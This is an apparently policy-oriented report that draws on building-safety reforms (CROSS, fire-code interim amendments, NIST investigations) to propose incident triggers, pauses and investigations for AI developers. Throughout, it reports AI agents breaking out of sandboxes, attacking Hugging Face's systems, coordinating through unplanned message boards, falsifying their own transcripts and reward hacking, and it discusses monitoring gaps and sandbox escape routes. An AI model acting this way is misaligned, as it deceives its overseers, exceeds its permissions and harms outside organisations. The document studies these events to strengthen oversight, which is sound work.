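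After the fire, Dame Judith Hackitt, who led the government's independent review of building safety, recommended building on an existing scheme called Confidential Reporting on Structural Safety, or CROSS (Designing Buildings, *Safety reporting proposals*). Engineers and other professionals can tell CROSS about a collapse, a near miss or a worrying design. Staff take the reporter's name so they can check the account, but they keep the name confidential, along with anything that would identify the project, product or firm. The reporter checks the final text before CROSS publishes it.

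The scheme is about twenty years old, according to Livesey (2025), in *What we’re learning from CROSS*. So it already existed when Lakanal House burned, but it dealt with structural safety and took in fire only where the two overlapped. It later expanded to cover fire safety in its own right, which was one of the first of Hackitt's recommendations to take effect, as IStructE's *CROSS expands its remit to include reporting on fire safety* notes. (IStructE is the Institution of Structural Engineers.)

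According to the Built Environment Journal, a magazine for surveyors, CROSS received more than 1,000 reports in 16 years, which is a little over 60 a year. Nobody knows how many near misses professionals did not report. But 60 a year is very few for a whole country's building industry, and reluctance to report seems a likelier explanation than a shortage of near misses.

Confidentiality is supposed to reduce that reluctance. Engineers may worry about their colleagues, their client's loyalty or their insurance, and IStructE argues that a confidential scheme lets them report without those concerns. That is a good reason to expect more reports, though it doesn't show how many more. But if a report hides the name of a product, people who have already installed it won't know that the warning applies to them. Under a similar scheme for AI, developers could learn how a model got out of a sandbox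 but not whether they were using the same model.

The Building Safety Act 2022 required a voluntary reporting system that is independent of both the government and the regulator, and that the UK government describes as one that does not assign blame. CROSS will fill this role until 2028, according to IStructE's *CROSS-UK named as the official Voluntary Occurrence Reporting System for building safety*. The Act also made some reports compulsory for higher-risk buildings, broadly tall blocks of flats. According to the Built Environment Journal, this duty covers any structural or fire safety incident that would probably put a significant number of people at risk of death or injury if left uncorrected. It therefore covers near misses as well as disasters, and it applies while a building is still being designed. Reporting smaller events remains voluntary, but CROSS also wants reports of these because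 they can come before larger ones.

These reforms are sensible, but they would not have solved the department's main problem, which was that no rule required anyone to decide what to do about the information it already had. That information included Connolly's tests, the coroner's letter and 14 letters from parliamentarians.

### What frameworks require after an incident

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework leaves a similar gap. OpenAI promises to assess the framework at least once every 12 months, and its lawyers also consider factors such as changes in the law, new model capabilities, better safeguards and "other incidents affecting the industry". OpenAI could have a serious incident, consider it, decide against an early assessment and still comply. A fixed trigger would remove that choice. The Preparedness Framework promises a review when OpenAI learns something significant, which leaves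 the company at least as much discretion.

OpenAI makes a firmer commitment elsewhere in the same document. EU law requires it to keep a report on the risks of each of its most capable models. If OpenAI has reasonable grounds to think that its case for accepting those risks no longer holds, it will reassess them and update the report as appropriate. A serious incident is one example it gives of what could provide such grounds. An incident can therefore require OpenAI to reassess the risks of one model without changing the rules that apply to all its models.

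OpenAI introduced the strictest rule after the Hugging Face break-in. When its monitors raise one of the most severe alerts, the staff on call have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

OpenAI is also writing a list of behaviours that staff must escalate. Its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the list will include attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents. OpenAI found that its agents' behaviour did not fit neatly into its existing categories of safety and security incidents. CROSS had a similar gap when it treated fire mainly as a matter for others. The list should help staff recognise and respond to incidents, but OpenAI has not said that any item on it will trigger a review of either framework.

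A developer can also learn from another company's incident, as Anthropic did in July, but only if companies tell each other what went wrong. OpenAI did not publicly disclose the episode on the German wiki until outsiders, led by the Nightingale Collective, had pieced it together from the wiki's edit history, as SiliconANGLE reported. OpenAI then voluntarily promised disclosure rules within weeks. Fortune (2026) reported that no US law required OpenAI to disclose incidents of this kind. EU law does set deadlines for reporting serious incidents to regulators, but a report can't prompt a review at another company if only the regulator sees it. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report about the wiki but would not say when.

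### A trigger rule with three levels

A developer could replace a list of factors with a rule like this:

| Level | What sets it off | What must happen |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Log | A model tries to cross a boundary, or models communicate by a route that nobody planned, even if nothing comes of it | Staff record it within a day in a log that every response team can read |
| 2. Review | A model gets across a boundary, or the same kind of Level 1 event turns up in unrelated runs | Someone outside the team doing the work decides in writing, within five working days, whether it may continue; without a decision, it stops |
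| 3. Reopen the framework | An outsider suffers harm, a Level 2 review finds that the framework doesn't cover what happened, or a second Level 2 event of the same kind occurs within 90 days | Within 30 days, the company publishes either a revised text or its reasons for keeping the old one |

The numbers are judgements, and a company could reasonably choose others. The rule makes no exception for events in which somebody failed to follow instructions, because English officials used such a failure to explain away the Lakanal House fire. The 30-day limit applies to a narrow question, so nobody can postpone the answer by making it part of a larger review.

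The early events at OpenAI show how these levels would apply. On 8 May an agent tried to attack the server that stored software packages, because it could not otherwise finish its task. The attack failed, so this is a Level 1 event. The note that another agent left on the server on 12 May is also Level 1. By 13 May other agents had found similar notes and were leaving their own. If any of these agents belonged to unrelated runs, the event would have risen to Level 2.

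However, an event can trigger a review only if somebody notices it. In the first staff sighting that OpenAI has reported, around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. This would have counted as Level 2 immediately, because the agents had crossed a boundary. If the team had logged it on 26 May, someone outside the team would have had to decide by 2 June whether the work could continue. The break-in at Hugging Face began on 11 July, more than five weeks after that deadline.

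The review would probably have reached Level 3 as well, since OpenAI's frameworks had little guidance on agents that set up their own communication channels. If the reviewer had missed that, the 27 June alert would have counted as a second event of the same kind. Either way, the on-call staff could not have settled the matter alone, and the leaders who later handled the server failure would have known about the message board.

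Even so, a review might not have prevented the break-in. The July rebuild failed because agents soon found another way out, and a June review that only closed the first hole could have failed in the same way. To prevent the attack, the reviewer would have had to keep the tests shut down or extend monitoring to them. OpenAI's accounts differ slightly on how clear the warnings were. It wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, but "should have" in the summary it published the same day.

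A rule written after an event can also easily be made to catch it. The Lakanal House fire is a somewhat fairer test. Its six deaths would have put it at Level 3 at once, and the department would have had 30 days to publish either new guidance or its reasons for keeping the existing guidance. Its reason was that the 2006 edition had dealt with the problem, but officials kept this largely to themselves. If they had published it in 2009, the fire service or the parliamentary group could have objected that the new edition still relied on Class 0. The rule would have helped much less after the Knowsley Heights fire, when the government did reopen its guidance but misunderstood what had burned.

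### Too many warnings

One objection to low triggers is that they produce more reports than anyone can read. CROSS relies on people choosing to write in and receives 60 reports a year, so the worry there is too few reports. AI developers, however, can collect reports automatically, and Anthropic's first search alone covered 141,006 test runs. If every attempt to cross a boundary went to a person, reviewers would soon be approving them without thinking.

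But Level 1 of the rule requires only a record. Reviewers can read a random sample of the log, and a small sample is enough to find common problems. If a fraction *p* of the entries have a particular fault, the chance of finding at least one of them in a sample of *n* is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. When one entry in a hundred has the fault, a sample of 300 will include at least one faulty entry about 95% of the time, whether the log has ten thousand entries or ten million.

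Random sampling works badly for rare events. If three runs out of 141,006 were serious, reviewers would have to read about 89,000 at random to have a 95% chance of finding even one. A developer therefore also needs software that picks out the worst-looking runs. That software will make mistakes, as Anthropic's new monitor would have done with the Mythos 5 case, so a random sample is still worth reading because it can show reviewers what the software tends to overlook.

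Pooling near misses across companies helps reveal patterns in events that are rare at any one company. If five developers each saw one unplanned message board a year, none would have two within 90 days, so none would reach Level 3 by that route. Together, they would see one about every ten weeks. A hint of this pattern appeared in 2026, when agents at both OpenAI and AISI left messages for other agents in places that nobody had set up for that purpose.

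England had a pool of this kind, and it did not help. BRE collected information about notable fires for the government under a long-running contract. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry found that in most of its reports BRE did little more than repeat news stories and assure the government that the regulations were working. BRE did not look for patterns over time or draw lessons from large cladding fires abroad. From 2012 it could not use these reports to recommend changes to the regulations or the guidance, and it knew that the government did not want any. Reviewers of pooled AI near misses would need the authority to reopen a framework, and they would need to report to someone who wanted their recommendations.

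## Interim measures before the cause is known

After an event triggers a review, somebody has to decide what may continue in the meantime. Investigators can take years to explain a failure, while similar nightclubs, towers or training runs continue. American fire-code writers have a standard procedure for this situation, the Tentative Interim Amendment (TIA).

### How a Tentative Interim Amendment works

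The National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) revises each of its codes every three to five years, and a revision takes about two years, according to a notice in the Federal Register. Between editions, it can make emergency changes called Tentative Interim Amendments (TIAs). A TIA is tentative because only a technical committee and the NFPA's Standards Council have approved it, without the full public review an ordinary change gets (Duval 2006, *NFPA Case Study*).

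Outsiders can propose a tentative interim amendment, but someone else must agree in writing that the NFPA should process it. In a case documented in a ballot memo by Yee (2023), *NFPA 1 Proposed Tentative Interim Amendment (TIA) No. 1711*, code consultant Robert Davidson proposed new text on battery storage systems, and Michael Snyder of the firm Dekra Process Safety gave the written agreement.

The committee's members then vote separately on whether the change is technically sound and whether the matter is an emergency. Three-quarters of the voting members must say yes to each question, according to the NFPA. The public can comment, and the Standards Council makes the final decision.

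Committees sometimes vote before the public comment period ends. Davidson's committee had to vote by 2 June 2023, but the public had until 12 July to comment. In 2026, by contrast, Health Facilities Management's *NFPA weekly update* listed an amendment on storing flammable liquids as open for comment until 5 March, and the publication later reported that the committee's ballot passed on 9 March.

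The separate vote on urgency is meant to keep people from using the fast route for a sound change that could wait. But "emergency" covers more than immediate danger. Davidson's proposal mostly updated passages copied into the fire code from an older edition of another standard, and the emergency he cited was an error or omission missed during the regular revision.

A TIA lasts only until the next edition. It automatically becomes a proposal for that edition, and the committee must reconsider it under the ordinary procedure. A state that has already adopted the code must adopt the TIA separately for the change to have legal force there.

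The ICC had no equivalent when one of its advisory committees wrote the *Temporary Interim Amendment (TIA) Proposal* (2018). Correcting a critical problem could take the ICC up to six years. Its board could make an emergency change by a two-thirds vote, but only to address an immediate threat to health and safety, and the governmental members had to ratify the change at their next annual meeting. The advisory committee wanted to copy the NFPA's procedure, which it believed had worked for a long time without abuse. This is weak evidence, because it is the opinion of industry representatives who wanted the same procedure. The committee had first drafted the idea in 2010, but the ICC's board folded it into a larger review, where it was overlooked for years.

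### The Station nightclub fire

On 20 February 2003, a band's fireworks set fire to foam on the walls of The Station, a nightclub in West Warwick, Rhode Island. More than 440 people were inside. Most headed for the main entrance, which soon jammed, and 100 people died. The club had no sprinklers, and NIST found that the 2003 model codes would not have required them in an existing building of that kind.

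The NFPA's committee on places of assembly met three weeks later, with survivors and victims' families present. It started work on three amendments, according to Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *NFPA Acts Quickly to Address Nightclub Disasters*, and asked a task force to work out how large a club could be without needing sprinklers. By late July, seven proposed amendments to two codes had reached the Standards Council, as Security Systems News' *R.I. fires sparks sprinkler debate* (2003) reported. The Council issued the amendments on 25 July, and they took effect on 14 August, 175 days after the fire.

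They required sprinklers in all new nightclubs and similar venues, and in existing ones that held more than 100 people. Owners had to inspect the exits before opening to the public and record each inspection. Every gathering except a religious service needed a trained crowd manager, and larger ones needed a manager for every 250 people. Venues could no longer admit more than 250 people without seats unless they had carried out a safety evaluation that satisfied the local authorities.

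None of these rules depended on how the fire had started, so the committee could act long before NIST finished its investigation in June 2005. The NFPA's code already restricted fireworks and foam of this kind. Sprinklers work regardless of what starts a fire, and clear exits and crowd managers can also help in emergencies that don't involve fire. Three days before the Station fire, 21 people had died in a crush at a Chicago nightclub, and the committee dealt with both disasters together.

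That investigation supported the decision on sprinklers. NIST's researchers built a mock-up of the stage area and part of the dance floor, and a standard sprinkler system controlled the fire they set. NIST's final report also recommended the same capacity cut-off of 100 for existing clubs. But its March draft had called for sprinklers in every nightclub, according to Insurance Journal's *Final U.S. Report on R.I. Nightclub Fire Urges Sprinklers, National Fire Code* (2005). The code already used 100 when NIST settled on it, so the match is weak evidence that the committee had picked the right figure.

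The NFPA's members made the amendments permanent in June 2005, and the Council issued the new editions that August. Those editions also required the main entrance of a new nightclub to be wide enough for two-thirds of the occupants instead of half, a rule that had not gone through the emergency procedure. It made sense to leave this for the regular revision, because a rule for new buildings would not have helped anyone in a club that was already open.

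States took longer to give the interim rules legal force. Duval records that Maryland adopted them in July 2004 and New Hampshire in October 2004. Rhode Island and Massachusetts wrote their own laws. A Rhode Island commission recommended giving nightclubs with a capacity of 150 or more until July 2006 to install sprinklers. Until a club installed them, it would have to admit 20% fewer people or keep a firefighter on duty. Conveniently, this restriction would end once the sprinklers were in place.

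### Withdrawing what the rules allowed

The NFPA added precautions after the Station fire. After the Northridge earthquake struck Los Angeles in January 1994, code officials instead withdrew approval for a standard welded joint between beams and columns, which engineers had been allowed to use without testing it for each project. Engineers had found cracks in these joints in many steel-framed buildings, but this was a near miss because none of those buildings had collapsed.

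In September 1994 the International Conference of Building Officials deleted the joint from its code by an emergency change, without a replacement ready. Engineers who wanted to build a steel frame then had to show, by tests or calculations, that their design would survive an earthquake. FEMA, the federal emergency agency, published interim guidelines in 1995 and its full recommendations in 2000.

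The officials could act without knowing why the joints had cracked, because nobody could still justify relying on them. The emergency change put the burden of proof on builders for the six years the research took. An AI developer is in a similar position when one of its models escapes from a sandbox that everyone had trusted. The developer may not know what a good enough sandbox looks like, but it can refuse to run anything in that kind of sandbox until the team using it has shown that its own setup is secure.

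Hong Kong's government acted much faster after the fire at Wang Fuk Court, a housing estate under renovation, on 26 November 2025. Flames spread through materials around the outside of the towers, including the netting on the scaffolding, and more than 160 people died. Some of the netting did not meet the fire standard when tested. A week after the fire started, officials ordered contractors across the city to remove scaffolding netting within days from buildings under major repair. Contractors could put netting up again only after samples taken on site passed a fire test.

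This order covered good netting as well as bad, and officials issued it long before any inquiry could report. Such a broad order is easier to defend for netting than for most things, because contractors can take netting down in a few days and put it back later. The Northridge change was far more expensive to comply with, and the Station amendments required owners to install equipment they could not sensibly remove if the investigation reached a different conclusion.

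### What OpenAI did

OpenAI's first measure was as broad as Hong Kong's. Immediately after the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI barred its most capable models from any run on its research clusters that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited and secure way to run code, then reviewed the workloads one by one to decide which could resume. It also halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release.

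OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the 7 August warning about Astra, also announced a pause on internal work with the model that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. A significant number of workloads were still paused on 18 August. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the new environments first, which was sensible because stopping safety research would delay the evidence needed to end the pause.

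OpenAI also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run so that it could first use smaller runs to see how the model behaved, check the safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment. The large run resumed on 28 August, ten days after OpenAI disclosed the hold. OpenAI said that new safety and security requirements were in place by then, and that it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

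OpenAI estimates that the new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers, though the figure varies a lot between workloads. Software first inspects a model's internal activity and passes anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting a concern. Under the 30-minute rule, staff must then pause the activity if they can't clear a serious alert within another 30 minutes. A dangerous run could therefore continue for about an hour after the system detects it, even if both time limits are met. That is still much shorter than in July, when the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems for parts of three days.

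According to Axios, OpenAI told reporters that the new measures were part of a broader tightening as models improved, not simply a reaction to the breach. That is plausible for the stricter rules on Astra, which was not involved in the intrusion, but less convincing for the first pause, which began immediately after the incident.

### What Anthropic did

On 19 August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's position that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might call for a pause like OpenAI's. Twelve days later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. (An environment is a task plus the software it runs in and the scoring that decides the reward.) Given the dates, this pause was probably under way when Axios published. Anthropic had also paused outside companies' cyber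 tests of its unreleased models and, briefly, its own cyber tests.

During the pause Anthropic built a classifier, a program that watches for a model trying to escape from a test or unexpectedly finding internet access. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also moved its riskiest internal cyber tests to stronger sandboxes and searched recent internal test records for escapes. In the tests that had used its sandbox software, it found no case of a model breaking out to reach something outside, but it did find mistakes in how staff had set up sandboxes, some of which models had exploited.

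Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with weakened cyber safeguards to follow new practices. Tests should run without internet access by default, and testers should check this before each test. They should have the model try to break out of the test environment under close supervision, and make sure every task has a solution. They should also phrase limits as instructions. "You should not access the internet" is better than "You do not have internet access", because the second can turn out to be false, as it did in the cases Anthropic reported in July.

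Like the sprinkler rule, most of these precautions would help under several explanations of what went wrong. Anthropic was still investigating why its models had kept attacking real systems, but a sealed sandbox limits the damage whether the model was reckless, confused about what was real or following a bad prompt.

Anthropic had already used interim measures before it knew about its own incidents. In February it saw signs of reward hacking in Mythos Preview, a model it was training, so it discarded three days of training and restarted from an earlier saved copy. In April it froze all changes to its training environments for about a month. It found problems in more than 10% of the environments and required staff to recertify each one they had fixed before using it again. Over the same period it moved about 150 product engineers to security, privacy and reliability work, and set strict criteria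 that each team had to meet before returning to its normal job. Most teams had met the criteria by early summer.

### Which measures had a way to end

Neither company published an expiry date for any of its July or August measures. OpenAI described its two-week pause only after it had ended. Most of the pauses had some condition for lifting them, as the table shows, but the lasting safeguards did not.

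| Measure | Test for lifting it | Last reported state |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: research runs with code or internet tools | Case-by-case check against new security controls | Some resumed by 18 August |
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on models meant for release | None published in advance | Ended after two weeks |
| OpenAI: Astra work below the new security standard | Meeting the standard | Many workloads still paused on 18 August |
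| OpenAI: largest training run | More evidence of alignment and working safeguards, with no pass mark | Restarted on 28 August |
| OpenAI: wider monitoring and the 30-minute rule | None | In force |
| Anthropic: outside cyber tests | Partners follow the new practices | Resumed by 31 August |
| Anthropic: its own cyber tests | None published in advance | Resumed by 31 August |
| Anthropic: higher-risk training environments | Manual review for some, an updated classifier for others | Most resumed by 31 August |
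| Anthropic: practices for outside testers | None | In force, with refinements planned |

Some tests in the table are also easier to check than others. A team can tell fairly objectively whether a workload runs in the required sandbox, but "more evidence of alignment" doesn't specify what evidence would be enough. OpenAI explained the restart of its largest run by citing new requirements, without saying which results had persuaded it. The decision may have been sound, but outsiders can't tell from that explanation whether the run met the condition or the company relaxed it.

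### Writing an interim amendment for AI

When a developer imposes an interim measure, it should decide what the measure covers, who is responsible for it, when it expires, and what evidence would justify lifting it or making it permanent.

The scope of interim measures should start broad and then narrow, as it did in OpenAI's first pause. While the cause is unclear, a company cannot know which runs are safe to leave out, and a harmless workload that it stops can resume later with some delay. A company should define the scope by something staff can check quickly, such as whether a run can execute code, because people will argue about whether a model is "risky".

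The NFPA's three-quarters vote is a poor model for imposing a pause. The NFPA needs broad agreement because its codes burden thousands of owners who had no vote. A developer that pauses its own training bears most of the burden itself, so one authorised person should be able to order a pause on grounds of urgency alone. Lifting the pause should be harder and require the signature of someone whose own deadlines don't depend on the run. OpenAI's 30-minute rule alerts the safety, security and research teams, but its August post did not say who decides if they disagree. This matters because reviewers can dismiss a valid warning, as some did at Anthropic when they mistook correct warnings about training environments for false alarms. The flawed environments stayed in use for longer than they should have.

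Expiry is the hardest part of building practice to copy. A TIA can last until the next edition because everyone knows roughly when that will be. AI frameworks have no fixed editions, so an interim measure needs a calendar date on which it expires. Indiana's interim rules, for example, lapse after at most 425 days, according to the State of Indiana. RESNET, which sets standards for rating homes' energy use, instead lets an interim change stay in force until something replaces it, but requires a draft of the permanent version for public comment within 120 days.

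RESNET's approach suits AI better. If a safeguard lapses when nobody acts, a developer under commercial pressure can get rid of it by doing nothing. But a measure with no fixed end date can outlast the reason for it, and interim advice can go too far, as England's did on cladding. Requiring the company to publish a decision by a deadline reduces that risk, provided it must give reasons for keeping the measure as well as for dropping it.

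Before testing whether a measure can be lifted, a company should set the result that would justify lifting it. OpenAI already had a suitable kind of test, which added decoy targets to the hardest ExploitGym tasks to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its task. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, targeted the decoys in 56% of the tests that simulated the original conditions, and that Astra never did. The company could have announced in advance that a large run would stay on hold until its model achieved a stated result on tests like these. One such test would not be enough, because a model could pass it and still misbehave in a setting very different from ExploitGym.

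Making a measure permanent requires different evidence. For the monitoring requirement, OpenAI would need to know how many real violations the system caught, how many false alarms it raised and whether a version that used fewer resources would have worked as well. OpenAI extended monitoring to all of Astra's work with tools on 7 August. If it had put a 90-day limit on the requirement then, it would have had to publish a decision by 5 November on whether to make it permanent. Instead it promised to add the new safeguards to its Preparedness Framework and gave no date.

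## Investigating the failure

Interim measures can work before anyone knows why a failure happened, but a permanent rule change usually needs a diagnosis, because different causes call for different rules. The United States has a standing arrangement for investigating why buildings fail, whereas AI developers have so far set up each investigation after the failure.

### The National Construction Safety Team

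After the World Trade Center fell in September 2001, the first engineers to study the wreckage worked with FEMA and had no power to secure evidence. Recyclers took away much of the steel before anyone examined it, and the engineers struggled to get the towers' plans. Congress responded with the National Construction Safety Team Act of 2002.

The Act lets the director of NIST send a team to investigate a building failure that killed many people or could have done, so it covers near misses too. The team should set off within 48 hours where practicable, and it must include people from outside NIST. The team can enter the site, inspect records and take evidence away, and NIST can issue subpoenas. The team's job is to establish the likely technical cause, examine the evacuation and emergency response, and recommend specific improvements to standards, codes and practice.

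NIST can't impose those recommendations, and it doesn't decide who was to blame. Federal law also keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages, which makes it somewhat easier for an engineer or manufacturer to explain a mistake. After a report is published, NIST staff argue for its recommendations on standards committees and in testimony at the ICC's hearings. NIST notes that even when a standards committee agrees, the ICC may reject the matching change to the model code.

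### The World Trade Center

NIST spent three years investigating the collapse of the two World Trade Center towers. Its investigators examined 236 pieces of recovered steel and interviewed more than 1,000 people. They concluded that the aircraft had knocked fireproofing off the steel, and that floors sagging in the heat had stayed attached and pulled the outer columns inwards until they buckled. FEMA's 2002 study had suggested instead that floors came loose and fell on one another.

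The two accounts imply different rules. In the first, the weak point was the connection between the floors and the columns. In the second, it was the fireproofing, and NIST thought the towers would probably have remained standing if it had stayed on. The ICC later required sprayed fireproofing in tall buildings to stick much more firmly to the steel.

NIST made 30 recommendations in October 2005 and added one in 2008, after investigating a third building on the site. It listed the standards and model codes that each recommendation would affect, so a committee could see which of its documents needed revision. It also kept a public record of progress.

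The ICC's 2009 codes contained 23 changes based on this work, including an extra stairway in the tallest buildings and elevators for firefighters. These changes don't match the 31 recommendations one to one, because a single recommendation could lead to several changes, and some recommendations were for research or training, which a code can't supply.

### Champlain Towers South

On 24 June 2021, part of Champlain Towers South, a 12-storey apartment block in Surfside, Florida, collapsed and killed 98 people. NIST launched an investigation within a week. In its preliminary findings, the team emphasised the deck around the swimming pool, whereas early press speculation had focused on sinking ground and salt corrosion. The deck's design had not met the building code of the time, and in places it fell far short. Builders had also misplaced some of the reinforcing steel, and later work had added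 heavy planters and paving. The team thought the collapse had more likely begun in the deck than in the tower.

If that is right, a stricter rule on strength would have done little, because the designers had not followed the existing one. Changing the rules on checking designs and inspecting older buildings would be more useful. Florida passed a law on inspections in 2022 without waiting for the investigation to finish. NIST planned to publish its final report in 2026, five years after the collapse, whereas the oldest AI safety framework has existed for little more than three years.

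### OpenAI's own inquiry

OpenAI published its technical report on the Hugging Face intrusion 36 days after disclosing the incident. Outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, checked key findings and suggested changes. OpenAI says its Safety and Security Committee oversaw the review.

In one of the inquiry's experiments, OpenAI measured how often a model attacked the surrounding infrastructure during ExploitGym, the hacking test its agents had been taking. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the software and standing instructions that ChatGPT normally uses. This suggests that the lack of these safeguards contributed greatly to the failure, whatever the model had learned in training.

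*OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a commentary on the discussion forum LessWrong, criticised the technical report for quoting almost no reasoning from the models or OpenAI's staff. The company's blog post did quote the models, but the missing staff reasoning matters more for revising the safety framework, because it might explain why the staff on call let the run continue on 27 June. OpenAI said it was still conducting a separate review of how it responds when models misbehave during training and testing.

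### METR and Redwood Research

OpenAI also let outsiders study the agents' behaviour. Two METR staff and one researcher from Redwood Research, which works on keeping misbehaving AI under control, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. METR took no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. METR published its findings on the same day as OpenAI. METR and Redwood's report ran to 91 pages and OpenAI's to 37, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

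METR published its own proposal for such investigations on 28 July, the day before it reached agreement with OpenAI. It wanted investigators to ask what "motives" drove the misbehaviour and how training and deployment gave rise to them, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The agreement covered the agents' reasoning but not how training had produced it, whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how well the safeguards had worked or whether OpenAI's planned fixes were adequate. OpenAI chose the period to be investigated, 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the first message board in May and the takeover of OpenAI's own research cluster on 19 July.

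The investigators had a copy of the message board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files, and eventually had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. Most transcripts were far too long for the three investigators to read, so they had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis and checked what they could.

The METR team's understanding changed with each visit. They began with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, and soon had about 285. On the second visit, they took 100 messages at random and tried to match each to the agent that wrote it. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the team could match only three of those to an agent. After METR described this gap in its draft, OpenAI invited the team back and supplied a much fuller set, with which they could match 99 of 100 messages.

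A report published after the first visit would have got two points wrong. On the third visit, the team discovered that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts, which then showed different commands from the ones the agents had run. At least 96 transcripts contained falsified entries. All the cases METR found were small, obvious tests, but it couldn't rule out subtler ones. The team also learned that "PHASEONE", which it had taken for a stage in a project, was the name of an agent that had handed out hundreds of assignments to others.

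The investigation also suggested a different main motive for the break-in. Most early coverage, including The Decoder's, had described the agents as trying to steal solutions to the test. METR looked at 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and found that about 60 mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored, while about 30 mainly wanted solutions or other agents' records. The split is rough because an AI sorted the agents and nobody had time to check its work closely. The motive matters because a developer can lock answers away from an agent that wants to steal them, but an agent worried about the scoring may need accurate instructions and a way to report that a task is impossible.

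METR searched the transcripts and found between three and six agents that thought about warning a human, but none of them did. Some thought reporting wasn't their job, and others saw no way to do it. A framework could address this by requiring developers to give every agent a channel for reporting other agents and to train agents to use it.

METR disclosed several limits on its investigation. It could not run the research model behind about 95% of the activity, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either. GPT-5.6 Sol, which read the evidence for METR, had also powered some of the attackers. METR found that this model's analysis often took the point of view of the agents it was reviewing, and in one case failed to make clear that an agent had acted deceptively. The investigators noticed no lies in the analysis, but they weren't confident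 they would have caught one.

### How Anthropic's diagnosis changed

On 30 July Anthropic still thought the test environment was mainly at fault. It saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own, and it was cautiously optimistic because the newest model had stopped on its own.

Based on that account, Anthropic planned closer monitoring of test transcripts, better tools for investigating them and stricter checks on outside testers. It thought Claude would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had clearly explained which systems were out of bounds.

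Five days later, AISI reported its own incident. AISI's tests deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, so a false belief about access could not explain the model's behavior. By 31 August, Anthropic had added motivated reasoning and recklessness to its diagnosis, and its later reruns left much less reason for optimism.

Anthropic had warned in July that three isolated incidents were not a controlled comparison. The early diagnosis was a reasonable reading of a few transcripts, but a transcript shows only what a model did once, so testing the diagnosis required reruns. Nobody could rerun OpenAI's research model after the company restricted access to it. Restricting access to a dangerous model is sensible, but investigators should still be able to run it in a sealed environment.

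Anthropic also tested what might have caused the recklessness. It trained a model on 80 real training environments in which cheating was possible, then placed it in simulated versions of the summer's incidents. In these simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other organisations' systems and tampered with its own reward. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave to the same degree. So training that rewards cheating can produce this kind of behaviour. The experiment doesn't establish that such training caused the real break-ins, and Anthropic does not think it was the only cause.

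Each explanation points to a different part of a safety framework:

- If the environment was at fault, the framework needs a stricter containment clause, requiring someone to confirm before every test that the sandbox is sealed, including at outside companies.
- If the model reasoned its way past the evidence, the monitoring clause should change, because a monitor can't rely on a model's own account of whether its target is real. Tests before release should also measure whether a model stops when it meets evidence that it is doing real harm.
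- If training made the model reckless, the framework needs a clause on training, such as a rule that nobody may use an environment until a reviewer has certified it.

The third clause would be new for most companies, since none of the nine elements that recur across their frameworks concerns the quality of training tasks. A developer that had revised its framework on 30 July would probably have written only the first clause, which would not have covered AISI's test.

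### What a report needs to contain

A report that supports a revision should explain what caused the failure and how confident the investigators are. It should identify the clause that failed, or note that no clause applied, and include enough evidence for others to check the account. Each recommendation also needs an owner, a named person or body that must act on it or explain why not. The coroner's recommendations after the Lakanal House fire had no effective owner.

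| Report | Cause | Clause | Evidence for outsiders | Recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST on the Trade Center towers | How each tower fell | Affected standards and codes listed | Extensive supporting reports | Directed to the bodies that write the rules |
| OpenAI, 26 August | Technical steps and four patterns of misbehaviour | Framework not among the plan's four parts | Short quotations and summary figures | OpenAI's own fixes |
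| METR, 26 August | Agents' behaviour and reasoning only | Out of scope | Methods, estimates of error and short excerpts | OpenAI's fixes out of scope |
| Anthropic, 31 August | One operational and two model failures, all provisional | None cited | Results of a training experiment | Fixes for itself and practices for outside testers |

All three AI reports explain what caused the incidents better than they identify which framework clauses to revise. OpenAI's plan covers containment, monitoring, alignment and incident response, and most of it is sensible engineering, but it doesn't specify which sentence of the *Preparedness Framework* should change. NIST's practice of listing the affected documents would be easy to copy. For the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI could have named the requirement for safeguards before large-scale internal use, stated whether it covered tests and proposed new wording.

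Publishing checkable evidence also lets readers find inconsistencies. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had between them solved all but 22% of ExploitGym's tasks, yet METR's report gives an estimate that 30 to 40% of its targets are impossible to exploit in the intended way. Either the estimate is too high or some of the correct answers came from cheating, which would matter to anyone using the scores to set a capability threshold.

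### Independence and its costs

On LessWrong, readers of METR's report praised the investigators but objected to the terms of the investigation. One argued that the work should not be called independent when OpenAI could redact the text and decide whether to invite METR back. That reader wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes, gets by law.

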